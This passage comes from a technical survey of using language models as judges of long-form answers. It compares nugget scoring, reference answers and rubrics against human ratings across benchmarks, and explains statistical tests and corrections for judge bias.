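A list of facts is a simple rubric, and the same approach works with broader criteria. In HealthBench (2025), OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, GPT-4.1 checks each answer against criteria written by physicians, taking one criterion at a time. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

Language models scored slightly lower in a later check on a small part of the data. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, tested several models as graders on 52 cases with physicians' verdicts from HealthBench. It used balanced F1, the average of the F1 scores for "criterion met" and "criterion not met". The models scored 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians, compared with 0.728 for the physicians against one another.

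The physicians' own agreement was modest, even though the grading was split into small yes-or-no questions. In the Japanese data, two physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.51. Their total scores for the same answer differed by 0.235 on average, where 1 is full marks. Splitting a judgement this way does make it easier to see where two graders disagree.

### Counting facts and what readers prefer

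TREC's correlations compare one nugget count with another. They show that a language model can do the counting, but not that the answer with more nuggets is the better answer. Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, tested this on Search Arena, a site where visitors compare two answers from chatbots that search the web. They used GPT-4.1 to write and match nuggets for about 5,100 comparisons, and also asked it directly which answer was better. Here are the results for the roughly 3,475 comparisons in which the visitor chose a winner:

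| | Nugget score | GPT-4.1 choosing directly |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner as the visitor | 54% | 66% |
| Tie | 23% | 2% |
| Opposite winner | 24% | 32% |

The direct judge matched more of the visitors' choices, but it also contradicted more of them, because it almost never called a tie. If a tie counts as half right, accuracy is 65% for the nugget score and 67% for the direct judge. Counting facts predicted preferences almost as well as asking the same model for an overall verdict, even though it did not measure style, layout or clarity. Neither method was especially accurate, and visitors' votes are a noisy standard.

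Nugget scores matched visitors' choices slightly more often on questions that needed a lot of knowledge (56% to 59%). They differed from visitors' choices most often on ambiguous queries. For example, one visitor typed only "Potatoes" and received one answer about history and nutrition and another about varieties and cooking. The first had the higher nugget score, but the visitor preferred the second. No checker could have fixed this, because the query didn't indicate which facts the visitor wanted.

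### What a better checker leaves unsolved

The crude parts of the older metric explain some of its poor results. GPT-4o can match a fact that is stated in different words, and with eight or nine vital nuggets on a list, each one changes the score by about 12 points instead of 33. Drawing the list from many documents also makes it less likely that one writer's mistake becomes the standard. These changes are enough to rank systems well when their quality varies widely. Nobody has tried the new method on the ELI5 study's answers, so it is unknown whether it would bring claim recall closer to people's scores there.

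Nugget scoring still counts only listed facts, which was the older metric's main weakness. Longer answers tended to get higher nugget scores in the 2024 track, though scores varied widely among answers of the same length. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) adds "avoid" nuggets for wrong or off-topic statements, but someone has to anticipate each error. Zhang and colleagues had their assessors mark any report that contradicted a listed answer. They used this mark for only 0.8% of labels, and it couldn't catch false statements about anything not on the list.

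Checking citations catches some of these errors, but it can't replace a nugget score. In the 2025 RAG track, the system whose sentences were best supported by their sources (0.84 out of 1) had the lowest nugget score (0.06) of the 20 systems graded by hand. Its answers contained almost none of the facts that the assessors considered vital.

*Insider Knowledge* (2026) points out a new problem with automatic lists. If a language model wrote the nuggets, a good system can produce much the same list and write its answer to match. Its score would then partly measure how well it predicted the list. Lists that people write without a model's help are harder to predict, but writing them takes two and a half hours per query, longer than any other part of the method.

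## What a reference answer and a rubric add to the judge

A judge can be given a list of nuggets that a good answer contains, but a reference answer or a rubric takes less preparation. The prompt that did well on ASQA and ELI5 in 2024 had both a reference answer and a rubric, so that study couldn't separate their effects. Other studies have run the same judge with and without them.

A reference answer gives the judge facts to grade against. For the question "Who ruled France in 1830?", the judge can check whether an answer names the same two kings as the reference, Charles X and Louis-Philippe, who replaced him that year. Without a reference, the judge has to supply those facts itself. But a good answer may differ from the reference, and a judge that compares the two texts too closely will mark it down. A rubric specifies which qualities count and how much, such as whether a missing king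 matters more than a clumsy sentence, but it usually supplies no facts.

### GPT-4 with and without a reference in 2024

In *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024) had small models answer 15 examples from each of 20 tasks in English and Swedish. Three people rated each answer's correctness from 1 to 3, and the majority score served as the standard. GPT-4 rated the answers on the same scale, once with the reference answer in its prompt and once without.

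The comparison uses Deutsch and colleagues' version of pairwise accuracy, which counts a tie as correct when the human ratings also tie. Because continuous scores seldom match exactly, this version treats two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, chosen to maximize the metric's accuracy. For ROUGE-L the threshold was 0.061, so scores of 0.30 and 0.34 count as a tie. GPT-4's scores needed no threshold because they are whole numbers.

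| | English, short answers | English, long answers | Swedish, short answers | Swedish, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with reference | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| BERTScore | 0.72 | 0.54 | – | – |
| GPT-4 without reference | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.48 |

On short English answers, giving GPT-4 a reference answer raised its accuracy by 25 points, and ROUGE-L did almost as well as GPT-4 with the reference. On long answers, the reference added 8 points in English and 3 in Swedish, and no method did well. GPT-4 with a reference was the best of the four methods in 2024, but it was only slightly ahead of BERTScore on long English answers.

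However, the "long" tasks asked for things like a title, a paraphrase of a question, or a sentence that connects two phrases, rather than long-form answers to questions. The results show what happens when many different outputs are acceptable, but not how GPT-4 judges a paragraph of explanation.

The 0.58 is also hard to interpret because ties were common. Across the English tasks, people gave both answers the same score in 56% of pairs on average, so a metric that called every pair a tie would have scored about 0.56. A metric that guessed at random, but called ties as often as GPT-4 did, would have scored about 0.40. The tie rate on the long tasks alone may differ. On the long English tasks, GPT-4 with a reference has a clearer lead in Kendall correlation, which gives no credit for matching ties. It scores 0.48, compared with 0.37 for BERTScore and 0.31 for both ROUGE-L and GPT-4 without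 a reference.

Without a reference answer in the prompt, GPT-4 graded too generously. It matched 84% of people's top scores but only 65% of their lowest ones. With a reference, it matched 81% of the top scores and 88% of the lowest. But on free-form tasks such as writing titles, it graded too strictly when it had a reference, probably because it marked down good answers that differed from the reference.

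A reference answer also doesn't include the scoring criteria. In one task, models had to reword a question as much as possible, and GPT-4 often gave full marks to answers that changed only one word, such as "bring" to "take". A rubric could have prevented this by stating how much rewording each score required.

The human raters also saw the references. If the raters relied on them, some of GPT-4's gain came from using the same references, as may have happened in the 2024 study of ASQA and ELI5.

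### Questions that the judge can't answer

If a reference helps by supplying facts, it should help most when the judge can't answer the question correctly on its own. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues tested this in *No Free Labels* (2025), using 160 new finance questions and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from the older MT-Bench benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and analysts with finance degrees marked each of the 1,200 responses correct or incorrect. A response with any error counted as incorrect. The team dropped the 13% of responses on which the analysts reached no clear verdict.

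Five of the models then served as judges. In the main test, a judge was given one correct and one incorrect response and had to pick the correct one. It had either no reference, its own answer as a reference, or a reference written by a human expert. The table gives the judges' agreement with the analysts (kappa), split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
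|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

If the correct response came first about half the time, GPT-4o's kappa of 0.30 means it picked the correct response in about 65% of pairs. With a human reference, it picked correctly in about 92%. The questions GPT-4o got wrong are probably harder in general, but difficulty alone can't explain the low agreement, because a human reference removed most of the gap on the same questions.

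An average over all questions would hide much of this problem. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, so its good judgements on those would outweigh its poor ones on the rest. The questions it can't answer also matter most for testing a model stronger than GPT-4o.

Letting the judge write its own reference helped only on questions it could already answer correctly. On the others, the reference contained the judge's mistake, and GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.16, although the margins of error overlap. MT-Bench came with references written by GPT-4, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 they checked were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3 because of a sign error.

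A wrong reference can be worse than none. Judges given deliberately wrong references marked many correct responses as incorrect. A reference taken at random from another question did not have this effect, presumably because it was clearly irrelevant. In a few cases, a judge identified the reference as wrong and disregarded it.

Correctness matters most in a reference, whoever wrote it. References that GPT-4o wrote and people then checked worked nearly as well as human-written ones. Checking a reference usually takes less work than writing one, but it still requires someone who knows the answer. Judges also tended to accept too many of their own wrong responses, and using references they had written themselves made this worse.

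Another option is to collect a few human labels and use them to correct the judge's biases. But *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, any such correction still needs at least half as many human labels as an evaluation without a judge.

The finance questions had definite answers, and each reference included the full working, so the judge had something close to an answer key. Open-ended questions, such as why people swear, have no such key. In LFQA-E, GPT-4o was given an expert-checked reference for every question and still matched only 62% of the English labels, partly because it sometimes misread the reference.

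### References and rubrics for very long outputs

Chen and colleagues tested references and rubrics separately in LongJudgeBench, their benchmark of outputs that average about 9,000 tokens. Their eight judges were seven models, one of which ran in two modes. The table gives the judges' mean accuracy in percent, calculated from the published scores. It leaves out creative writing, which had no suitable references.

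| What the judge had to assess | Plain prompt | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a worked solution reaches the right answer (VerifyBench) | 55 | 55 | 82 | 78 |
| Research reports, text only | 55 | 71 | 63 | 70 |
| Research reports with tables and figures | 42 | 48 | 42 | 47 |
| Structure of scientific surveys | 55 | 62 | 61 | 49 |
| Content of scientific surveys | 58 | 49 | 54 | 53 |
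| Insight of medical reviews | 52 | 48 | 50 | 50 |
| **Average** | **53** | **55** | **59** | **58** |

References raised the average by 6 points, but by only 2 when VerifyBench is excluded. On VerifyBench, the judge only had to check one final answer against the correct one. Rubrics made no difference on VerifyBench but added 16 points on text-only research reports. Experts had scored those reports for comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well they followed instructions, and the plain prompt didn't name these criteria. In the 2025 study of three datasets, more detailed criteria also improved GPT-4o's agreement with people on ASQA.

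Giving the judge both a reference answer and a rubric was not reliably better than giving it only one. Using both lowered its accuracy on the structure of surveys to 49%, from about 61% with either alone. In these prompts, the judge ranked four surveys at once, which together ran to about 115,000 tokens before any reference or rubric.

VerifyBench also supports the idea that references supply knowledge the judge lacks. With a reference, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 40% to 80%. GPT-5.2, a much newer model, gained less, from 71% to 82%, presumably because it could solve more of the problems itself. GPT-4o-mini's 40% is worse than random guessing on a yes-or-no question, which can happen if a judge accepts most solutions and most of them are wrong.

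The published averages are not a fair test of whether references and rubrics help only weak judges, because the plain-prompt averages include creative writing and the others do not. In those averages, GPT-4o-mini goes from 39% with a plain prompt to 56% with both aids, while GPT-5.2 goes from 46% to 45%. On the same six tasks, GPT-4o-mini goes from 37% to 56% and GPT-5.2 stays at 45%.

GPT-5.2's average accuracy stayed about the same with both aids, but its accuracy on text-only research reports rose from 47% to 70%, and its accuracy on the structure of surveys fell from 42% to 15%. A developer who grades research reports should add the rubric.

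The scoring rule counts a judge as right only if it gives the same verdict as the experts, including ties. For research reports, the judge scores one report at a time, and the benchmark then compares the scores of reports on the same question. The experts' scores are weighted averages that rarely tie, so a judge that gives two reports the same score, such as 8 out of 10, usually gets that pair wrong. A judge that tied on half the pairs and was right on 80% of the others would score 40%.

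For this reason, guessing does not score 50% on every task, although Chen and colleagues use 50% as their baseline. In Doostmohammadi and colleagues' data, people often rated answers as tied, so a judge gained accuracy by calling ties, whereas in Chen and colleagues' data it usually loses accuracy by doing so. The two studies' accuracies are therefore not comparable, even though both are often in the fifties.

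The benchmark also counts missing judgements as wrong, whether the prompt was too long for the judge or its safety rules made it refuse. Adding a reference makes the prompt longer, so the judge is more likely to exceed its limit. GPT-5.2 scored 15% on survey structure, with a rank correlation close to zero. Picking winners at random would have scored about 50%, so many of its errors were probably ties or missing judgements rather than reversed choices.

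References look less useful when agreement is measured by rank correlation, which penalises ties less. Across the four report and survey tasks for which the paper gives it, the mean Spearman correlation was 0.40 with a plain prompt, 0.44 with a rubric and 0.37 with a reference. These results favour a good rubric over a reference for long documents with no single right answer.

Judging accuracy fell as outputs got longer for worked solutions, surveys and reports with tables and figures, but showed no steady decline in the other three datasets. Length can still mislead a judge. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's direction was uncertain. The response ran to about 12,000 tokens but spent only a few sentences on that problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87.

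The order of the texts often decided the verdict. With a plain prompt, in 79% of creative-writing pairs, GPT-4o-mini chose the same position (first or second) even when the two texts were swapped. GPT-5.2 did so in 56% of the medical pairs. The benchmark averages both orders, so each of these pairs counts as half right, which pulls a judge's accuracy towards 50%. Kimi-K2.6 did this in 11% of the creative-writing pairs and 23% of the medical ones, so long texts don't make such errors inevitable.

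### Answers that a judge can check

Agreement can be much higher when the reference settles what is right. *VeriWeb* (VeriGUI Team, 2025) is a set of 302 research tasks for AI agents that search the web. A typical task asks for the film with the best return on its budget, along with its director, cost and box office. The answers contain about six items on average, and OpenAI's o3 model scores each response from 0 to 10 against the correct answer. (An appendix names GPT-4.1 as the judge instead.)

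To check the judge, people rescored 50 responses from one agent. Their scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the judge's, and 92% of them were within two points of the judge's score. This correlation is well above the 0.76 and 0.72 that GPT-4 reached on ASQA and ELI5, but the sample made a high correlation easier to get. It included ten responses from each fifth of the judge's scale, so it had as many very good and very bad responses as middling ones, even though the agents' responses were seldom fully correct in practice.

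The judge was also stricter than people on middling responses:

| Judge's score | Responses | People's score was in the same band | People's score was in a higher band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to under 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 to under 4 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 to under 6 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 6 to under 8 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 8 to 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The judge and the human raters chose the same band for only 24 of the 50 responses, and the raters chose a higher band for the other 26. With a pass mark of 8, the judge would have passed 10 responses and the raters 19. Like metric A in the invented example at the start, this judge ranks answers well, but its scores need correcting before anyone applies a pass mark.

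One judge can apply the same reference answer more strictly than another. GPT-5 and o3 each scored the same four agents eight times. Each judge's averages barely changed between runs, and both ranked the agents in the same order. But GPT-5 scored one agent 5 points out of 100 lower than o3 did, apparently because it often rejected responses that mixed the correct answer with irrelevant material.

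Even checkable references can contain mistakes. One published example in *VeriWeb* is a question about when several ships sank. Its reference answer gives 1906 for the *Lusitania*, the year the ship was launched, instead of 1915. A judge that relied on this reference would mark the correct date as wrong.

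## When an LLM grader can stand in for human annotators

Whether an LLM judge can replace human annotators depends on how its scores will be used. The judge in *VeriWeb* ranked responses well but was too strict to use with a pass mark.

### What a high correlation can hide

*GroUSE* (Muller, Loison and colleagues, 2024) provides 144 unit tests, small cases that each have a known right result, for judges of answers based on source passages. In one type of case, the answer is right and complete but lacks a citation, so it should get full marks for relevance and completeness and zero for faithfulness to the sources. In another, the answer repeats an absurd claim from the passages and should get full marks, because the judge's job is to compare the answer with the passages.

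The team also measured how well each judge's scores on 200 other answers correlated with GPT-4's.

| Judge | Correlation with GPT-4, relevance | Correlation with GPT-4, completeness | Tests passed, relevance | Tests passed, completeness | Tests passed, all six criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.60 | 0.51 | 72% | 42% | 53% |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3 8B | 0.62 | 0.57 | 89% | 82% | 81% |
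| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.64 | 0.62 | 62% | 25% | 55% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.59 | 0.43 | 81% | 61% | 75% |

Prometheus 2 8x7B is built from Mixtral 8x7B, a general model, and trained specifically for judging. It correlates slightly better with GPT-4 than Mixtral does but passes far fewer unit tests. To pass a unit test, a judge must give the right score to an answer with one particular fault, so ranking answers in the right order isn't enough.

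Part of the gap arises because the tests require a judge to leave a criterion blank when it doesn't apply, while Prometheus learned only to give scores from 1 to 5. The correlations also measure agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people, although GPT-4 passed 95% of the tests, close to the human rate of 96%. GPT-4o passed 86%.

Disagreement among raters can also make a judge look better than it is. If two people label an item differently, their agreement on it is zero, so even a random third label can't do worse. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows this effect on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs. Five people had labelled each pair by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

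Across all pairs, Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement with the majority label was 0.72 by Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, and people's agreement with one another was 0.70. On the 58% of pairs where all five people agreed, the model's agreement was lower than theirs, at 0.83 against 1.00.

That comparison is too harsh on the model, because people score 1.00 on those pairs by definition. A fairer comparison leaves out one person at random and uses the pairs where the other four agree. Based on the published shares, the left-out person would match the other four on about 92% of these pairs in MNLI, and the model would match them on about 88%. On SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind, the figures are about 91% and 80%. The model was therefore slightly worse than another person on MNLI and clearly worse on SNLI, although the overall figures for SNLI (0.63 and 0.68) look close.

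The annotators who scored ELI5 answers in 2024 often disagreed, which may have made GPT-4 look more accurate than it was. Measuring GPT-4's error only on answers that all three annotators scored alike would be a better test.

A judge's correlation with people also doesn't show whether it uses the whole scale. When Mistral Large rated the coherence of news summaries from 1 to 5, its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.56 with people's. But it gave no summary a 1 and almost none a 5, while the median human score was 5 for 24% of them, so its scores would greatly undercount the summaries people consider excellent.

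### The alternative annotator test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a yes-or-no test of whether an LLM judge matches a group of annotators about as well as one of the group's own members does.

1. At least three people and the judge score the same 50 to 100 answers.
2. Leave out one person. For each answer, measure how close that person's score is to the scores of the remaining people, and do the same for the judge.
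3. Compute $\rho_{\text{judge}}$, the share of answers on which the judge is at least as close as the left-out person, and $\rho_{\text{person}}$, the share on which the person is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether $\rho_{\text{judge}} > \rho_{\text{person}} - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ lets a judge be slightly worse than a person because it costs less.
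5. Repeat this for each person. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The fourth step uses a paired t-test. For each answer, let $d_i$ be 1 if the person is closer, −1 if the judge is closer and 0 if they tie. With $\bar d$ as the average of these values and $s$ as their standard deviation,

$$t = \frac{\bar{d} - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

The judge wins if $t$ is far enough below zero. Testing several people would produce too many wins by chance, so the method also applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, a standard correction for multiple tests.

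Calderon and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs the most. The choice can decide whether a judge passes, so a reported pass means little without the value of $\varepsilon$. Suppose the judge is closer on 30 of 100 answers, the left-out person is closer on 32, and they tie on 38. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the p-value is about 0.01, and a judge that got this result against each of three people would pass. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the p-value is about 0.16 and the judge would fail.

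GPT-4o, prompted without worked examples, passed on six of ten datasets. The tasks ranged from labelling restaurant reviews to scoring images of skin lesions, but none was long-form question answering. The closest was MT-Bench, in which people choose between two chatbot conversations, and none of the six models passed on that dataset.

The 2024 study of ASQA and ELI5 had the right design for this test, with three annotators and 75 answers per dataset, but running the test would require each annotator's individual scores. Other studies have too few ratings per answer, or different people rating different answers. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the method for studies where different people rate different answers. It repeatedly draws a few human scores for each answer, replaces one with the judge's score, and compares agreement within this mixed group with agreement among people alone. The judge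 passes only if the data show that the mixed group's agreement is not meaningfully worse, so it fails if the sample is too small to tell. About 100 answers are often enough. Language models passed about half of the tests on real data.

### Judge's Verdict: correlation first, then kappa

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 LLM judges in two steps. Three expert annotators compared 1,994 answers with reference answers and scored each one 0, 0.5 or 1. Thirty-six judges passed the first step, which required a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score.

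The second step measures how closely the judge's kappa with the annotators resembles their kappa with one another, which averaged 0.801. It expresses the difference as a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the judge and the human average:

$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

A judge passes if its $z$ is above −1, and 27 did. Han and colleagues call the four with a $z$ above 1 "super-consistent" and suggest that they may be either more reliable than people or insensitive to reasonable differences of opinion.

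The OpenAI models had mixed results:

| Judge | Correlation | Kappa | z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.874 | 0.806 | 0.90 | Passed both steps |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.862 | 0.792 | 0.41 | Passed both steps |
| GPT-4o | 0.818 | 0.728 | −1.55 | Failed the second |
| GPT-4 | 0.811 | 0.723 | −1.73 | Failed the second |
| GPT-5-chat | 0.809 | 0.720 | −1.85 | Failed the second |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.804 | 0.709 | −2.16 | Failed the second |
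| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.793 | 0.703 | −2.52 | Failed the first |

A judge can pass with a kappa below 0.801. GPT-4.1 has a positive z-score with a kappa of 0.792, and the lowest kappa among the passing judges is 0.753. Han and colleagues explain that the human average changes depending on which judge is in the group. Judging by the z-scores, that average was usually close to 0.78.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o failed by modest margins, and both would have passed with a cut-off of −1.96, the usual limit for statistical significance. The spread $\sigma_{\text{human}}$ also comes from only three people, so a different three could have moved the cut-off.

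The fixed correlation threshold is a bigger problem for long answers. Many of the questions in this benchmark have short factual answers, and the annotators agreed closely. On ELI5, the annotators' average correlation with one another was 0.56, so a fourth annotator like them would correlate at about 0.67 with their average and fail the first step. On ASQA, a fourth annotator would reach about 0.84 and pass. The alternative annotator test suits long answers better because it compares the judge with human annotators on the same answers.

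### Combining a judge with a small human sample

A developer can estimate a system's average score by having people score a small random sample of answers and an LLM judge score all of them. The human sample gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate, while the judge's average is precise but may be biased. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes how prediction-powered inference combines the two.

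Suppose that people and the judge both score $n$ randomly chosen answers from one system, and the judge alone scores $N$ more. Let $\bar h$ be the average human score, $\bar m_n$ the judge's average on the same $n$ answers, and $\bar m_N$ its average on the others. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat{h} = \bar{h} + \lambda(\bar{m}_N - \bar{m}_n)$$

If the judge scores the sampled answers higher than the rest, they probably are a little better, so the formula lowers the average human score. The weight $\lambda$ controls the size of this correction.

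For example, if people give 100 answers an average score of 75, and the judge averages 62 on those answers and 60 on the other 2,000, then with $\lambda = 0.8$ the estimate is 75 + 0.8 × (60 − 62) = 73.4. If the judge were 10 points harsher on every answer, its averages would be 52 and 50, but the estimate would still be 73.4 because a constant bias cancels in the subtraction. Claim recall's scores on ELI5 were far too low, but a constant gap would not affect this estimate.

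Random errors don't drop out, and the correlation $r$ between the judge's scores and people's determines how much the judge helps. If $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_m$ are the standard deviations of the human and judge scores, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_h^2}{n} + \lambda^2\sigma_m^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{N}\right) - \frac{2\lambda r\sigma_h\sigma_m}{n}$$

The first term is the variance of the human average alone. The second is the noise that the judge's two averages add, and the third is the noise that they cancel because the judge and the people scored the same $n$ answers. Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives the best weight:

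$$\lambda^* = \frac{r\,\sigma_h/\sigma_m}{1 + n/N}$$

Substituting this weight into the variance leaves

$$\frac{\sigma_h^2}{n}\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{1 + n/N}\right)$$

A purely human sample has variance $\sigma_h^2$ divided by its size, so the combined estimate is as precise as a human sample of size

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \dfrac{r^2}{1 + n/N}}$$

The table below estimates how many human scores would be as informative as 100 human scores plus 2,000 more judged answers, based on the correlations from the 2024 study. The last column uses each correlation's 95% interval.

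| Dataset | Automatic score | Correlation | 100 human scores are worth | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | GPT-4 | 0.762 | 224 | 167–305 |
| ASQA | Exact-match recall | 0.478 | 128 | 108–164 |
| ELI5 | GPT-4 | 0.715 | 195 | 147–267 |
| ELI5 | Claim recall | 0.429 | 121 | 105–152 |

If human scores have a standard deviation of 25 points out of 100, the average of 100 human scores has a 95% margin of error of about 4.9 points. Adding exact match scores lowers the margin to 4.3 points, and adding GPT-4 scores instead lowers it to 3.3.

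These figures are somewhat optimistic. Each human score in that study was the average of three people's ratings, so 100 scores took 300 ratings. With one annotator per answer, GPT-4's correlation on ASQA falls to about 0.70, and 100 scores would be worth about 188. The formula also requires the correlation within one system's answers, which in the 2025 study averaged only about 0.4 on ASQA for GPT-4o with a plain prompt. At that value, 100 scores would be worth about 118, though the formula applies only roughly because this is a rank correlation. The calculation also assumes that the developer knows the best weight, but in practice the developer has to estimate it from the same small sample.

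### How large the savings can be

Judging more answers soon adds little. With unlimited judged answers, the formula becomes $n/(1-r^2)$, which raises GPT-4's figure on ASQA only from 224 to 238. Even then, 100 human scores would be worth 1,000 only if the correlation were 0.95.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that no unbiased method can beat this formula when answers are scored only as right or wrong and people score a random sample of them. It also proves that if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the system's answers, $r^2$ is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most double the value of the human scores.

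GPT-4's $r^2$ of 0.58 on ASQA is consistent with this limit, because GPT-4 was grading weaker models on a six-point scale with a reference answer in its prompt. The limit is more likely to apply when a developer uses an older judge on a new, stronger system. A reference answer could help the judge overcome the limit by making a response easier to judge than to write, as it did for GPT-4o on the finance questions it couldn't answer itself.

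The paper's experiments mostly fit the theory. On exam questions (MMLU), the gain stayed below a factor of two except when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, the gain with GPT-4 never reached a factor of two. Earlier studies that used language models as judges rarely found gains above 50%, and a 2018 study of older metrics found a gain of about 10%.

A judge can agree with people often and still be useless for this purpose. If a system answers 90% of questions correctly, a judge that marks every answer correct will agree with people 90% of the time, but its scores can't show whether the human-rated sample was unusually good or bad.

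### Using the judge to choose which answers people score

The judge's scores can also improve the sample of answers that people score. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, recommend sorting all the answers into ten groups by the judge's score, having people score a random sample from each group in proportion to its size, and averaging the human scores with each group weighted by its size. This prevents the sample from containing too many good or bad answers by chance.

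Liu and colleagues tested this on three sets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems with 1,000 answers each. After they grouped the answers, the best fixed correction from the judge's scores cut the squared error by only another 1% to 5% in their main tests. Grouping and correcting use much of the same information, so a developer who has done one gains little from adding the other.

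The final average in this procedure contains only human scores, so a poor judge makes the groups less useful but doesn't bias the average. Taking extra answers from groups where the judge seemed uncertain sometimes reduced the error further, but it increased the error when the judge was confident about answers on which human scores varied.

### Comparing and ranking systems

A bias that is constant for one system can be different for another, and then it doesn't drop out of a comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a striking example from the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of that difference were:

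| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with one set of error rates for both systems | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with each system's own human labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw scores put the wrong system ahead, and the shared correction made the error worse. Only the third method put the correct system ahead, but it overestimated the lead so much that its interval excludes the true value.

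Mistral Large was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures this with Youden's $J$, the share of right answers that the judge passes plus the share of wrong answers that it fails, minus 1. A judge that guesses has a $J$ of 0. Mistral Large's $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The shared correction divides by $J$, so with a $J$ of 0.1, a 2-point error becomes a 20-point error.

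An LLM judge can reverse the ranking of two systems that are both more accurate than it is. Suppose a judge with no reference answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 84 right, and uses its own answers as the key. System A gets the same 84 right plus 6 more, and system B gets them right plus 12 more. The judge marks A correct on those 84 and on the 10 questions they both got wrong, so A scores 94. B shares only four of the judge's mistakes, so it scores 88. Each system loses a mark for every question it gets right and the judge gets wrong, and B has more of these. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that this reversal always happens under these conditions.

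In less extreme cases, LLM judges can rank systems well without any correction, as GPT-4o did with the 45 systems at TREC in 2024. Among methods that do correct the averages, Liu and colleagues found that one with less error in each system's average could still be worse at picking the best system.

Fiedler also recommends what to report when using a judge. A paper should state whether its scores are raw or corrected, how many human labels the correction used, and whether those labels came from each system or just one. It should also give the judge's error rates and say which sources of randomness the confidence intervals cover. A paper comparing systems should show how much the error rates differ between them. If these figures look bad, the paper should weaken its claim rather than switch to whichever correction gives the most favourable result.

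Fiedler's measures are designed for right-or-wrong scores. For long answers scored on a graded scale, the nearest equivalents are the correlation within each system and the average gap between the judge's scores and human scores. Elangovan and colleagues would also report agreement separately for the items that human raters agreed on.

### Grading single answers

Errors that cancel in an average remain in the scores of single answers. If human scores on ASQA have a standard deviation of 25 points, even perfectly rescaled GPT-4 scores would have a typical error of 16 points, so human raters could easily give 45 or 75 to an answer that GPT-4 scores at 60. A developer who sets a pass mark could have people check the answers near it.

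An LLM judge can make confident mistakes. Muller and colleagues tested RAGAS, a popular toolkit for scoring answers, with GPT-4 as the judge. An earlier study had found that RAGAS scores correlated with human ratings. But RAGAS gave an answer about the orbits of Pluto and Neptune only 0.75 for faithfulness, even though the sources supported every statement. The answer included some irrelevant facts, which should have affected only its relevance score.

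Unit tests are a good way to find faults in an LLM judge, because a developer can write an answer with a particular error and check whether the judge detects it. The alternative annotator test is also useful because it compares the judge with people answer by answer. A pass means the judge is roughly as good as one more annotator, who would also make mistakes.

### Judging expert subjects

Three of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues used have ratings from experts. GPT-4o passed on one of them:

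| Dataset | Task | Items | Share of experts GPT-4o beat | Average share of items on which it was at least as close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTeen | Assess emotional support for queer young people | 880 | 75% | 0.77 |
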